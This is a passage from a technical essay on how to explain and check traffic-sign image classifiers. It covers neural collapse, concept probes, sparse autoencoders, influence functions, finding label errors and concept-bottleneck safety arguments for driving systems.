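For traffic signs, the race looks less hopeless than Sarkar suggests. He calculates that fifty people would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million photographs at 30 seconds an image. At the same pace, one person could check GTSRB's 39,209 training images in about eight weeks. The networks needn't keep growing either, since IDSIA's committee of small networks already beat the average human. Sarkar's argument applies more strongly to end-to-end driving models, which have no separate sign classifier that anyone could keep small.

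### The condition for full trust

The NIST paper describes its visual analysis of subgraphs and individual units as the limitation of the current work and leaves replacing it to future work. It also assumes that the pattern in a group of units corresponds to something a person could name, such as the shape of a sign, and states only that there "may" be such a relationship.

The 2022 paper refers to a "fully trusted" model, and Reese and colleagues state that explanation requires the training images, the test images and the trained model to be available for in-depth analysis. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the purpose of TrojAI, which concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and have little or no access to the training data. A car maker could write access to the data into its contract with a supplier, and probably should for a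 safety-critical component. But a regulator examining a model built on somebody else's pretrained network may find that nobody involved has the original images.

Even with full access, the condition covers only images that the analysts already have, which excludes every frame that a car's camera records on the road. Reese and colleagues write that trust in the model's predictions on any other images would be limited, because people who hide triggers and people who look for them keep adapting to each other.

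## Other accounts of what a network keeps from its training images

A NIST fingerprint shows how much of each unit's range a class uses, but not which features of a sign the network responds to or which training photographs led to those responses. Other researchers have studied these questions through the geometry of the network's last layer, what units and combinations of units respond to, and the training images themselves.

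### The geometry of the last layer

A classifier reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, and computes its class scores from them. IDSIA's network has 300 features, which together form a vector, or arrow, in a 300-dimensional space. Each class also has a vector in that space, made up of the 300 weights that lead to its output unit. A class scores highly when the image's feature vector points the same way as the class's weight vector.

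Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured these vectors in 480 networks, using three architectures and seven sets of images. They trained each network for hundreds of passes, long after it had classified practically every training image correctly. At that stage the error can't fall any further, but the loss still can, because training keeps pushing the probability of the right class from 0.99 towards 1. During this last phase, the features of very different networks moved towards the same simple arrangement. Papyan and colleagues named it neural collapse and described it by four properties:

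1. All training images of a class end up with nearly the same feature vector, the class mean.
2. After subtracting the average of all the class means, the means have equal lengths, and the angle between any two of them is the same and as large as possible.
3. Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network in effect picks the class whose mean lies nearest to the image's features.

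A short calculation gives the angle. Take $C$ vectors of length 1 that sum to zero and have the same cosine $c$ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $C$, from each vector multiplied by itself, plus $C(C-1)c$ from the pairs:

$$0 = C + C(C-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For 43 classes the cosine is −1/42, or about −0.024, which is an angle of 91.4 degrees. No arrangement of 43 such vectors has a lower average cosine, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative.

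This shows an engineer exactly where the network puts "stop", but it leaves out most of what a person knows about signs. In GTSRB's class list, which *Defuse* (2021) reproduces, the 30 km/h limit is class 1, the 80 km/h limit is class 5 and the stop sign is class 14. These labels don't indicate that the two speed limit signs differ by a single digit. After a full collapse, the 30 sign is as far from the 80 sign as from the stop sign, and the network gives "80" and "stop" the same score for a training image of a 30 sign. Papyan and colleagues point out that the network is then no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. That can only be true of images like the ones it trained on, because in fog a 30 sign will still look more like an 80 sign than like a stop sign.

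The network probably picks up the resemblance at first. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) followed networks as they learned the thousand classes of ImageNet, which the dictionary WordNet arranges into broader and narrower categories. The networks learned to separate the broad categories early and the narrow ones later. A comparison with random groupings of the same sizes showed that this wasn't just because large groups are easier to guess. By the end of training, the relations between classes had disappeared from the last-layer features. A sign classifier would presumably separate round signs from triangular ones first, then learn the digits, and finally lose the resemblance among speed-limit signs from its last-layer features.

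#### Labels, not photographs, set the angles

Most of the theory behind neural collapse leaves out the images. It treats the features of each training image as numbers that training can set freely, and works out which values minimise the loss. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, point out that such a model can't capture any effect of the input, and they cite an experiment in which collapse occurred even with random labels. Since the theory also holds for random labels, it can't explain much about what the network kept from its training images.

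Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, separates the sources of the pattern. The usual label is a one-hot code, a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other, which treats all classes alike. This symmetry singles out a set of equally spaced directions for the class scores, and the usual loss selects the same directions for any fixed length of the score vector. Explaining the pattern in the features and weights requires further assumptions, because two sets of features can produce identical scores but have different angles between them.

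Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, studied what happens with other label codes. ("Class encoding" here means the target numbers in the label, not the representation inside the trained network.) They used the free-features model with a squared-error loss and balanced classes. The images of a class still collapse to one point whatever the code, but the weights don't always align with the class means. Rotating the label code rotates the optimal weights and leaves the features where they were, so the two no longer line up, although the network classifies just as well. The weights and class means always remain aligned up to a rotation or reflection.

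Researchers do not yet know which label codes lead to equal angles. Massion and colleagues conjecture that, with balanced classes, the class means take the equal-angle form, possibly shifted from the origin, only if the label code has that form too. If they are right, an engineer could make the network keep the resemblance between the 30 and 80 signs by giving them similar codes. But the engineer would then have supplied the resemblance, much as in a classifier built from named concepts.

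On at least one task, networks keep the structure of the problem without such help. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studies networks that learn addition modulo 97, which is clock arithmetic with 97 possible answers. Neural collapse would spread the answers at equal angles over 96 dimensions, but the networks arrange them in order around a circle in two. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that training usually places on large weights. The equal-angle arrangement has a slightly lower loss, but the circle has a lower total once the penalty is added. The same may not happen with speed limits. They also have a natural order, but a photograph of a sign has much less mathematical structure than a sum, and the benchmark never requires the network to compare two limits.

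#### Unequal classes and unfinished training

GTSRB's training set is imbalanced, with 2,250 images of the 50 km/h limit and 210 of the 20 km/h limit. When the loss is an ordinary average over all images, common classes dominate it, and the angles depend on how many images each class has. If the imbalance is severe enough, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge into one. *Space Alignment Matters* (2025) calls this minority collapse and says it causes severe misclassification of rare classes.

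Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that a small change to the loss restores the equal angles. Instead of averaging over all images at once, the program averages within each class and then across the $K$ classes:

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} L_{k,i}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, and $L_{k,i}$ is the loss on the $i$-th image in that class. In GTSRB, one image of the 20 km/h speed limit sign would count as much as 10.7 images of the 50 km/h sign.

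Whether an engineer should want the equal angles back is less clear. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) argues that for classes with fewer images than a certain threshold, squeezing all the features into one point does not minimise the expected error, and that rare classes should keep some spread. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues locate the minimum of the training loss, while *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* addresses performance on images the classifier hasn't seen, and only that performance matters on the road.

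Li and colleagues also consider classes with no training images. A manufacturer might reserve such a class for a sign it hasn't photographed yet. At the minimum of the loss, the weight vectors of all these classes are identical and at right angles to those of the known classes, so the network can't tell the unphotographed signs apart.

Many networks never reach full collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes on unaltered images, whereas IDSIA stopped after about 25 passes and randomly distorted the images in each. Longer training might not be enough. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains why the loss can approach zero without collapse in a common setup that penalises large weights in the last layer but not large features. Training can shrink the weights and enlarge the features, which lowers the penalty without changing the scores. *Representations and generalization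 in artificial and brain neural networks* holds that inspection of real feature layers doesn't support the collapse hypothesis. Given the 480 networks, that seems too strong for training images, but it is a fair description of new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that in many realistic settings the features of training images collapsed but those of test images did not.

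Even collapsed features can retain information about the images beyond their labels. Yang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. A network trained on the five merged labels collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, corresponding to the original classes, and these remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. Yang and colleagues clustered the features without using the original labels, then trained a simple classifier on the result. This recovered the ten classes with more than 93% accuracy on test images, about what the same architecture achieves when trained with all ten labels.

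An engineer can check the geometry of a sign classifier with very little computation, since 43 classes give only 903 pairs of weight vectors. A cosine near 1 between the vectors of two rare signs suggests that the network hardly separates them. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses departures from the collapsed geometry to choose which test images people should check first. Partial collapse can also be useful. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) track the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them at every layer. Where this ratio falls during training, the later layers are mostly compressing classes that earlier layers had already separated. Sciandra and colleagues could replace these later layers with a small classifier and lose little accuracy, which leaves a smaller network that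 is easier to examine by any method.

The distances between 43 points don't show whether the network recognises a stop sign by its octagonal shape or by its letters. To find out, researchers have to look at what the features respond to. They can also look beyond the last layer. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that patterns of positive and negative activations, similar to those behind the NIST utilization values, separate the classes well before collapse sets in.

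### What units and directions respond to

The simplest idea is that one of the network's units detects red borders. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, looks for such units using images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. It marks where each unit is most active and measures how well those regions overlap with each kind of outlined area. If a unit's regions overlap enough with red borders, the method labels it a red-border detector.

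*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers moved on from matching each concept to a single unit. That approach is too simple because a network usually spreads information over many units. Net2Vec and TCAV, a method that uses concept activation vectors, instead represent a concept as a weighted combination of units. For example, an engineer runs images with and without a red border through the network and records the activations at one layer. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier's weights form a vector whose direction represents "red border" at that layer.

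A linear probe uses the same arithmetic to test whether a layer contains particular information. If a linear classifier can read the speed limit from the activations of layer 5 but not from those of layer 2, the network must have made the digits easy to separate between those layers. Sciandra and colleagues describe a version that trains one probe per layer and looks for the first that reaches 95% of the full network's accuracy.

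#### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe has the same weakness as the common states that the NIST team found on the sky. It shows that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it to reach its decision. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, the last layer separated airplanes from dogs clearly enough to recover the original classes, even though the network gave both the same label and its training had never rewarded it for telling them apart.

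Testing whether the network uses a direction requires changing the activations along it and checking whether the scores change. TCAV does this for very small changes. For each stop-sign image, it computes how fast the score for "stop" changes as the activations move in the "red border" direction, and it reports the share of images for which the score rises.

#### Units with several meanings and sparse autoencoders

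Many units respond to several unrelated things. A unit might be active for both red borders and bare branches, in which case no single label would be right. Researchers call such units polysemantic and often explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A 300-dimensional space can hold only 300 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features occur in any one image, their overlap does little harm.

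A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small second network that takes the activations of one layer, converts them into a longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two steps as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

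where $e$ is the list of activations, $z$ the longer list, and $\hat{e}$ the reconstruction. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ come from training, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training rewards a close reconstruction and few non-zero entries. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction among the activations, given by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. For a layer with 300 units, an engineer might choose 2,400 entries, look at the images that activate each one most strongly, and hope to find one for red borders and another for branches.

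Researchers first used sparse autoencoders on language models and have since applied them to vision models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) comes closest to the case of traffic signs, since it studies a classifier trained to recognise types of aircraft. Several of the features correspond to recognisable parts of the aircraft. To test whether the network used the features, Sharma blurred the matching image patches, suppressed individual features, and measured how the class scores changed. Some features remained mixtures, and the method located them only coarsely in the image.

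It is hard to measure how well such features match human concepts. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the Monosemanticity Score, which is high if the images that most strongly activate a feature resemble one another. This score could mislead on GTSRB, which has 30 images of each physical sign, because a feature that had memorised one particular sign would score highly.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard measures of interpretability with a more demanding test. In this test, a language model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activations and guesses what the feature responds to. A language model then uses only that guess to predict the feature's activations on other patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The standard measures agreed neither with this score nor with one another. An assessor should therefore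 give little weight to a single "interpretability" number for a traffic-sign classifier.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, propose a better test. They match features to attributes that people have labelled, such as a bird's striped belly, and then test the features on pairs of synthetic images that differ only in that attribute. A feature that encodes stripes should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear, while one that merely correlates with stripes, perhaps because striped birds tend to sit on reeds, should not change. In larger autoencoders, features matched the labelled attributes better statistically but often responded worse to the controlled changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

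They also list ways an autoencoder can divide concepts badly. It may split one concept among several features, merge concepts that usually occur together, or leave gaps in a general feature where more specific ones respond instead. Merging seems a particular danger on German roads. Speed-limit signs there always have both a red border and black digits, so an autoencoder trained on few other combinations may not learn to separate them.

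The test should be easier for signs than for birds. Sign faces are standardised drawings, so an engineer can render a 30 and an 80 in the same street scene, or a stop sign without its letters, and see which features change. This could show that a feature everybody thought responded to the digit 3 responds to something else, but it wouldn't show where the network learned that response.

### Which training images led to a prediction

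If a classifier labels a new 30 sign as an 80, an engineer may want to know which of the 39,209 training images contributed to the error. The clearest definition of an image's contribution is counterfactual: how much the loss on the new sign would change if the network were trained again without that image. IDSIA needed two hours to train each network, so at that speed, retraining once for every image would take almost nine years.

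Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Instead of deleting a training image $z$, they gave it a slightly different weight in the loss. *DCS* (2026), which applies the method to copyright, sets out the steps. If $R(\theta)$ is the average loss over all $n$ training images for a network with weights $\theta$, the reweighted network has the weights

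$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z;\theta)\big]$$

At the minimum, the slope of the expression in brackets is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows that the weights start to move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Deleting the image amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the loss on the new sign changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{new}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

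The term on the right, $\nabla L(z)$, lists how the loss on the training image would change with each weight, which measures how strongly training on that image changes the weights. The Hessian, $H$, contains the second derivatives of the average loss and describes its curvature. Where the curvature is strong, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other images, so $H^{-1}$ makes the resulting weight change small. The term $\nabla L(z_{\text{new}})$ measures how much that change affects the loss on the new sign. A positive result means that deleting the training image would raise this loss, so the image was helping. Images with large negative results are suspected of harming the prediction.

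A model with one weight illustrates the approximation. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. Removing the 6 lowers the average to 2, a fall of 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the formula predicts a fall of 0.75, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in how much the 6 counts. With thousands of numbers instead of four, the error would be negligible.

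IDSIA's deep network has 1.54 million weights, so its Hessian has about 2.4 trillion entries, or more than nine terabytes of data, and programs have to approximate the inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse, but neither is usually true for deep networks.

#### Retraining as a check

Researchers can check the formula's predictions by running the actual experiment on a few images. Basu, Pope and Feizi did so in 2021 and found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of language models, reports that the estimates are also highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. Changing only the starting weights changes the result, as in the NIST simulator, and for a blurred sign this change can easily exceed the effect of removing one of the 39,209 training images.

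*MathaMAGICal* (2026) avoids the problem by studying a single training run. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the result depends only on the data. It then computes the data's influence exactly by differentiating through every step of training. Retraining in the same order tests the predictions directly. The scores are valid only for some training recipes, because the method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data.

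For a car, this is arguably the right question, because the manufacturer sells one specific network, not the average of all the networks it might have trained. But to answer it, the engineer needs a complete record of the training run, including the starting weights, the order of the images and every random distortion applied to them. A supplier would have to keep this record from the start.

Influence scores can also mislead when images come in groups. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard method estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member, but this additivity comes from the approximation and need not hold when a network is actually retrained. In GTSRB, removing one image of a physical sign changes almost nothing, because 29 similar images remain. The sum of these 30 tiny effects may therefore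 be far smaller than the effect of removing all 30 images.

Leaving out whole signs makes more sense. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) removes all images of one animal at a time and measures how well a linear probe can still find a concept. It retrains only the probe, which takes little compute but doesn't measure any effect on the network itself. GTSRB's training images show about 1,300 physical signs. Retraining IDSIA's network once without each sign would have taken about 110 days in 2011 and would be much quicker on current hardware. For a classifier this small, an engineer can run the experiment that influence functions approximate, although averaging out the randomness of training would take several runs per sign.

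*STRIDE* (2026) found on several datasets that most of the influence on a prediction came from a small fraction of the training examples. If this is also true of traffic signs, an engineer might have only a few dozen images to examine after a failure.

### Finding mislabelled and missing images

Wrong labels are a problem in driving data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports clear errors in Cityscapes and KITTI, two widely used collections of street scenes. For traffic signs, it is also hard to decide what the possible labels should be. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), which covers signs from around the world, reports no known globally valid classification of them and notes that annotators couldn't keep track of all the classes even if there were one.

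Influence functions can help find labelling errors by measuring each training image's influence on itself. If a single image of a 30 sign is labelled as an 80, no other image supports that label. The network fits it only because the image is in the training set, and the loss on the image would rise steeply if it were removed. An engineer can sort the images by this value and check the highest first. However, if the annotator labelled all 30 images of one physical sign at once, the other 29 support the same mistake, so each image gets a low value.

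The clusters that Yang and colleagues found suggest another way to catch such a batch. If the "80" class contains several mislabelled 30 signs, their features may form a small separate cluster within the class, and an engineer would only need to check one image from each cluster. Nobody seems to have tested this on traffic signs, and a handful of signs may be too few to form a detectable cluster.

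Some strong methods for finding label errors are simpler and need neither a Hessian nor a record of the training run. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) looks for places where a trained network disagrees with the label, and takes the network's uncertainty into account. People confirmed 25 of 50 suspected errors for traffic lights and signs. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) inserts errors into the labels on purpose and trains a detector to find them. An engineer who only wants to clean up the labels should probably start with these methods, and use influence scores to look for the cause of a specific misreading.

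Missing images are harder to find. An influence score can rank only existing images, so it can't show that a training set lacks snow-covered stop signs. The geometry of the last layer helps when a whole class is rare or empty, because the class's weight vector then lies close to those of other rare or empty classes. But if a class has hundreds of images that all show signs in daylight, as in GTSRB, its mean and weight vector can look normal.

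## The case for classifiers built from named concepts

An engineer can choose how a classifier represents a stop sign before training it, instead of working out the representation afterwards. For example, the classifier can be made to output "octagonal", "red" and "STOP lettering" before it outputs a class. A concept code for German signs needs about 43 entries, each a yes-or-no answer to a question that anyone can understand, whereas the NIST fingerprint of a ResNet101 contains 4,862 unnamed numbers. A safety requirement can refer to one of these entries, and a tester can measure how often the network gets it right. Borg's missing trace link can therefore end at a specific entry inside the network.

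### From image to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the design for grading knee x-rays and identifying birds. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of concept values, and the label predictor $f$ turns that list into a class:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The label predictor never receives the image, so everything it uses has to pass through the concepts.

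A German roadworks sign is a white triangle with a red border and a symbol of a person digging. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a bottleneck model for GTSRB with 43 concepts, four of which apply to this sign. Its code differs from that of the yield sign in a single entry:

| Sign | White | Red border | Triangular | Construction-site symbol | Other 39 concepts |
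|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.91 for these four concepts and values near zero for the rest. Rounded, these values match the roadworks row, so the label predictor returns "roadworks". If mud on the sign lowers the last value to 0.3, it rounds to 0 and the values match the yield row instead.

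Engineers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, $g$ learns from images with their true concepts, $f$ learns from true concepts with their classes, and the engineer connects the two afterwards. Sequential training produces the same $g$ but trains $f$ on the values that $g$ predicts, so $f$ can learn to compensate for typical misreadings. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a combined loss:

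$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the concepts get. For the birds, *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports results with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gives the class far more weight than any single concept. The training method hardly affected the bird models' error rates for predicting concepts, which ranged from 3.1% to 3.4%. It has a larger effect on what other information the concept values contain.

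### A safety argument for a construction-zone assistant

Costa de Araujo and his colleagues, mostly from Humboldt University of Berlin and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, wrote their safety argument for an assistant that controls a car on the highway and detects construction zones. When the sign classifier detects a roadworks sign, the system prompts the driver to take over, so the dangerous error is missing a sign.

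The team sorted the 43 concepts into five groups and gave each group a rule that software can check while the car is driving:

| Group | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main colour | blue, red, white, yellow | exactly one |
| Border colour | red, white | at most one |
| Shape | round, square, triangular, octagonal | exactly one |
| Number | digits | at most three |
| Symbol | construction site, ice and others | at most three |

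The safety requirement is that the classifier shall detect roadworks signs. For an ordinary network, the team could refine this into only two measurable requirements, a minimum recall (the share of real roadworks signs that the network finds) and a minimum precision (the share of its roadworks reports that are correct). With the bottleneck, the team can add a minimum recall for each of the four concepts on images of roadworks signs. This narrows the semantic gap because the specification now includes some of what people mean by a roadworks sign.

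#### What the bottleneck cost

Costa de Araujo and colleagues used sequential training and rounded the concept values to 0 or 1. They compared the resulting classifier to an ordinary network with the same architecture as the concept predictor, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different starting weights.

| | Concept bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
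| Best accuracy | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Mean precision, averaged over classes | 96.70% | 98.66% |
| Mean recall, averaged over classes | 95.72% | 98.63% |

On GTSRB's test images, the mean accuracies correspond to about 336 errors for the bottleneck and 119 for the ordinary network. The bottleneck's recall for roadworks signs was also about two percentage points lower on average. The team attributes these results to the rounding and a lack of fine-tuning, and says it aimed to improve the safety argument rather than the accuracy. A manufacturer would still need a very good reason to accept nearly three times as many errors.

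#### What the concepts reveal about failures

In return, the engineers can see which concept caused an error. The best bottleneck model misclassified one roadworks sign as a yield sign because it had not detected the construction-site symbol.

The team ranks failures by severity using the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which the predicted code differs from the true one. The missed roadworks sign has a distance of 1. The worst example, a badly degraded picture of an ice warning that the model classified as "keep right", has a distance of 7. The model also detected none of the three concepts of a partly shaded priority-road sign and reported "no entry". It had found no main colour and no shape, so the runtime rules would have caught this error.

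But the rules would not have caught the missed roadworks sign, because white, red border and triangular is a valid combination that satisfies all five. The Hamming distance also ranks this failure as the mildest possible, although it is the most important one for the assistant to avoid. The distance measures how badly the model misread the picture, which is useful for finding poor images but is a poor measure of danger.

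The team also counted how often correct concepts and correct classes occurred together in the test images:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues take the zero as a sign that the model is internally coherent. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because all images of a class whose concepts are correct give the label predictor the same input. The predictor therefore only has to learn 43 input-label pairs to get a zero. The 57 images are more interesting because the model gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. In one, it correctly recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit but reported a red border that the sign does not have.

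#### Which goals the concepts support

The safety case follows a template by Burton and Herd, with one top-level goal, that the system satisfies its safety requirements, and five goals below it. The team claims that concepts support four of these five:

- **Specification (G2):** Concepts describe the possible inputs in more detail than 43 class names.
- **Design (G4):** The model has a layer that people can read and rules that limit the effect of known weaknesses.
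- **Performance (G5):** Testers can check the four additional requirements.
- **Operation (G6):** The rules can detect some failures while the car is driving.

The remaining goal (G3) concerns whether the data are sufficient. Concept labels could help here too, because engineers could count the images that show each concept.

The contribution to the specification is the most convincing, because a better description of a roadworks sign is useful whatever the network does with it. The contribution to operation is weaker, given the failure that passed every rule. The team acknowledges that the concept predictor is still a black box. The trace link now reaches an output named "construction-site symbol", but how the network computes that output is as obscure as before.

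### Choosing codes that expose mistakes

An engineer could have predicted the confusion between roadworks and yield signs without training a model. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, compared the codes of all triangular signs in GTSRB. The yield sign's code differed in only one entry from 14 of the other 15, so a classifier that missed a single symbol could mistake almost any warning sign for a yield sign.

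They fixed this by splitting "triangular" into "triangle pointing up" and "triangle pointing down", which increased these distances from 1 to 3. A roadworks sign with a missed symbol now has the code white, red border, triangle pointing up, which matches no sign in the table. This code differs from the yield sign's code in two entries and from the roadworks sign's in only one, so a program that picks the nearest class no longer chooses "yield". A program that accepts only listed codes would raise an alarm.

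If two codes differ in $d$ entries, it takes $d$ misreadings to turn one into the other, and a check against the list detects any smaller number. Most warning signs still differ in only two entries, and "pedestrians" and "children crossing" differ in only one. Heidemann and colleagues consider confusing these two signs unlikely to affect safety.

The code has a more worrying weakness among the speed limits. It records only which digits appear on a sign, so 120 km/h is coded as 0, 1 and 2, and 20 km/h as 0 and 2. If the network misses the 1, it reads 120 as 20, and a car on the motorway might brake hard. A separate concept for three-digit numbers would make the two codes differ in two places instead of one. Incomplete concept lists are therefore a problem, but for signs an engineer can find many of the gaps by comparing the codes in a table.

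#### One network for each concept

Heidemann and her colleagues trained a separate network for each of their 44 concepts and assigned each image to the class with the nearest code. This gave an accuracy of 97.66%, or 96.01% if they rounded the concept values first. Accuracy on individual concepts, with equal weight given to images with and without the concept, ranged from 83.3% for an arrow pointing to the bottom left to 99.996% for the stop symbol.

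Separate networks make it easier to repair a weak concept. To improve the exclamation-mark detector, the team added Belgian and African signs, which needed a label only for that symbol and could fall outside the German classes. The detector's accuracy rose from 91.05% to 95.52%. Similar additions for three other concepts brought the whole classifier's accuracy to 97.83%, with about 21 more test images classified correctly.

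The gain is small, but the other 40 networks did not change. Retraining an ordinary classifier to fix one sign can change how it classifies all the others, so testers have to check every sign again. The drawback of using 44 networks is their combined size. Each is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, so together they have nearly 500 million, more than 300 times as many as one of IDSIA's networks.

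#### Concepts as a second opinion

*Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson, 2022) argues against deriving the class from the concepts. A misread concept can then change the class to match, so comparing the two does not reveal the error, as happened with the missed roadworks sign. The proposed network instead outputs the class and the concepts side by side, and software raises an alarm if they do not match.

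They chose concepts by how many confusions each could expose. If a concept applies to $G$ of $N$ classes, it can expose a confusion only between a class that has it and one that does not, which is a share of

$$\frac{2G(N-G)}{N(N-1)}$$

of all possible confusions. With 43 classes, a concept unique to one sign covers 4.7% of them, and one that applies to about half the signs covers 51%. Karimi and colleagues identified twelve concepts and found that five worked about as well: round, triangular, red, black, and the digit 0.

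A test of the method used adversarial images, in which small, deliberate pixel changes cause errors. With the strongest changes, the network misclassified 88 of 100 images, and checking its predictions against its own concepts exposed 72 of these errors (81.8%). Checking two ordinary classifiers against each other exposed 77. Combining the concept check with a second classifier exposed 86 (97.7%). On average across three strengths of change, the concept check alone exposed 62.2% of errors, and the combination with all twelve concepts exposed 92.1%.

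These percentages do not account for false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image would score 100%. The five concepts also do not distinguish between speed limits, because all eight in GTSRB are round, have the same colours and contain a 0. If the network classifies a 30 sign as an 80 but gets all five concepts right, the check finds no contradiction.

Brunner and colleagues had proposed a similar check in 2019 that needs no change to the classifier. They calculated a linear map from the last hidden layer to 49 attribute values in five groups: shape, colour, crossed out or not, pictogram, and number. Choosing the highest value in each group gives one of 10,440 possible combinations, of which at most 43 belong to real classes. When the classifier mistook "end of no overtaking" for "no overtaking", the attributes were round, red, crossed out, cars and no number. No German sign has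 this combination, so the check rejected the prediction. The red attribute also suggested a cause for the mistake, since the camera lens had left red fringes in the images.

The same team measured the angle between the attribute vector and the correct vector for the predicted class, instead of rounding to a combination. This score detected errors almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout, an established method that runs the network 100 times with random units switched off, but needed only one run.

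| Approach | Concepts | Source of the class | Result on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | 49 attribute values | ordinary classifier | 99.27% accuracy, with a fast error check |
| Karimi and colleagues | 12, of which 5 suffice | separate output of the same network | 81.8% of errors exposed under the strongest attack |
| Heidemann and colleagues | 44 | nearest concept code | 97.83% accuracy |
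| Costa de Araujo and colleagues | 43 | learned from rounded concepts | 97.34% mean accuracy |

For automated driving, using concepts to check an ordinary classifier's output seems better because it keeps that classifier's accuracy, but it no longer guarantees that the class depends on the concepts, so the concepts don't explain the decision.

### What the concept labels teach

Labelling every GTSRB training image with 43 concepts would take about 1.7 million judgements. The GTSRB projects instead fill in one table with a row for each class, which needs only 1,849 entries. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) calls such labels class-level, because every image in a class gets the same labels.

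Even building the table takes work. In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) generated one from the class names in the Mapillary collection, then had to correct 728 of its 2,000 entries after checking it against pictures.

A more serious drawback of class-level labels is that a concept's label can duplicate a class's label. Only one class in GTSRB has a construction-site symbol, so in the training data the label for that symbol is identical to the label "roadworks". A network that recognised roadworks signs by a patch of orange barrier in the background would also score perfectly on detecting the symbol. Requiring a network to detect the symbol therefore adds little to requiring it to recognise the sign. "Octagonal" and "STOP lettering" also always occur together, so a network has no basis in the training data for distinguishing them.

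Like the label codes that Massion and colleagues studied, a concept table specifies only the outputs, so the network doesn't have to use the symbol or the digits to produce them. Costa de Araujo and colleagues list correlated concepts as a threat to their results. One remedy is to train the network on invented signs.

### Checking rules in a network that already exists

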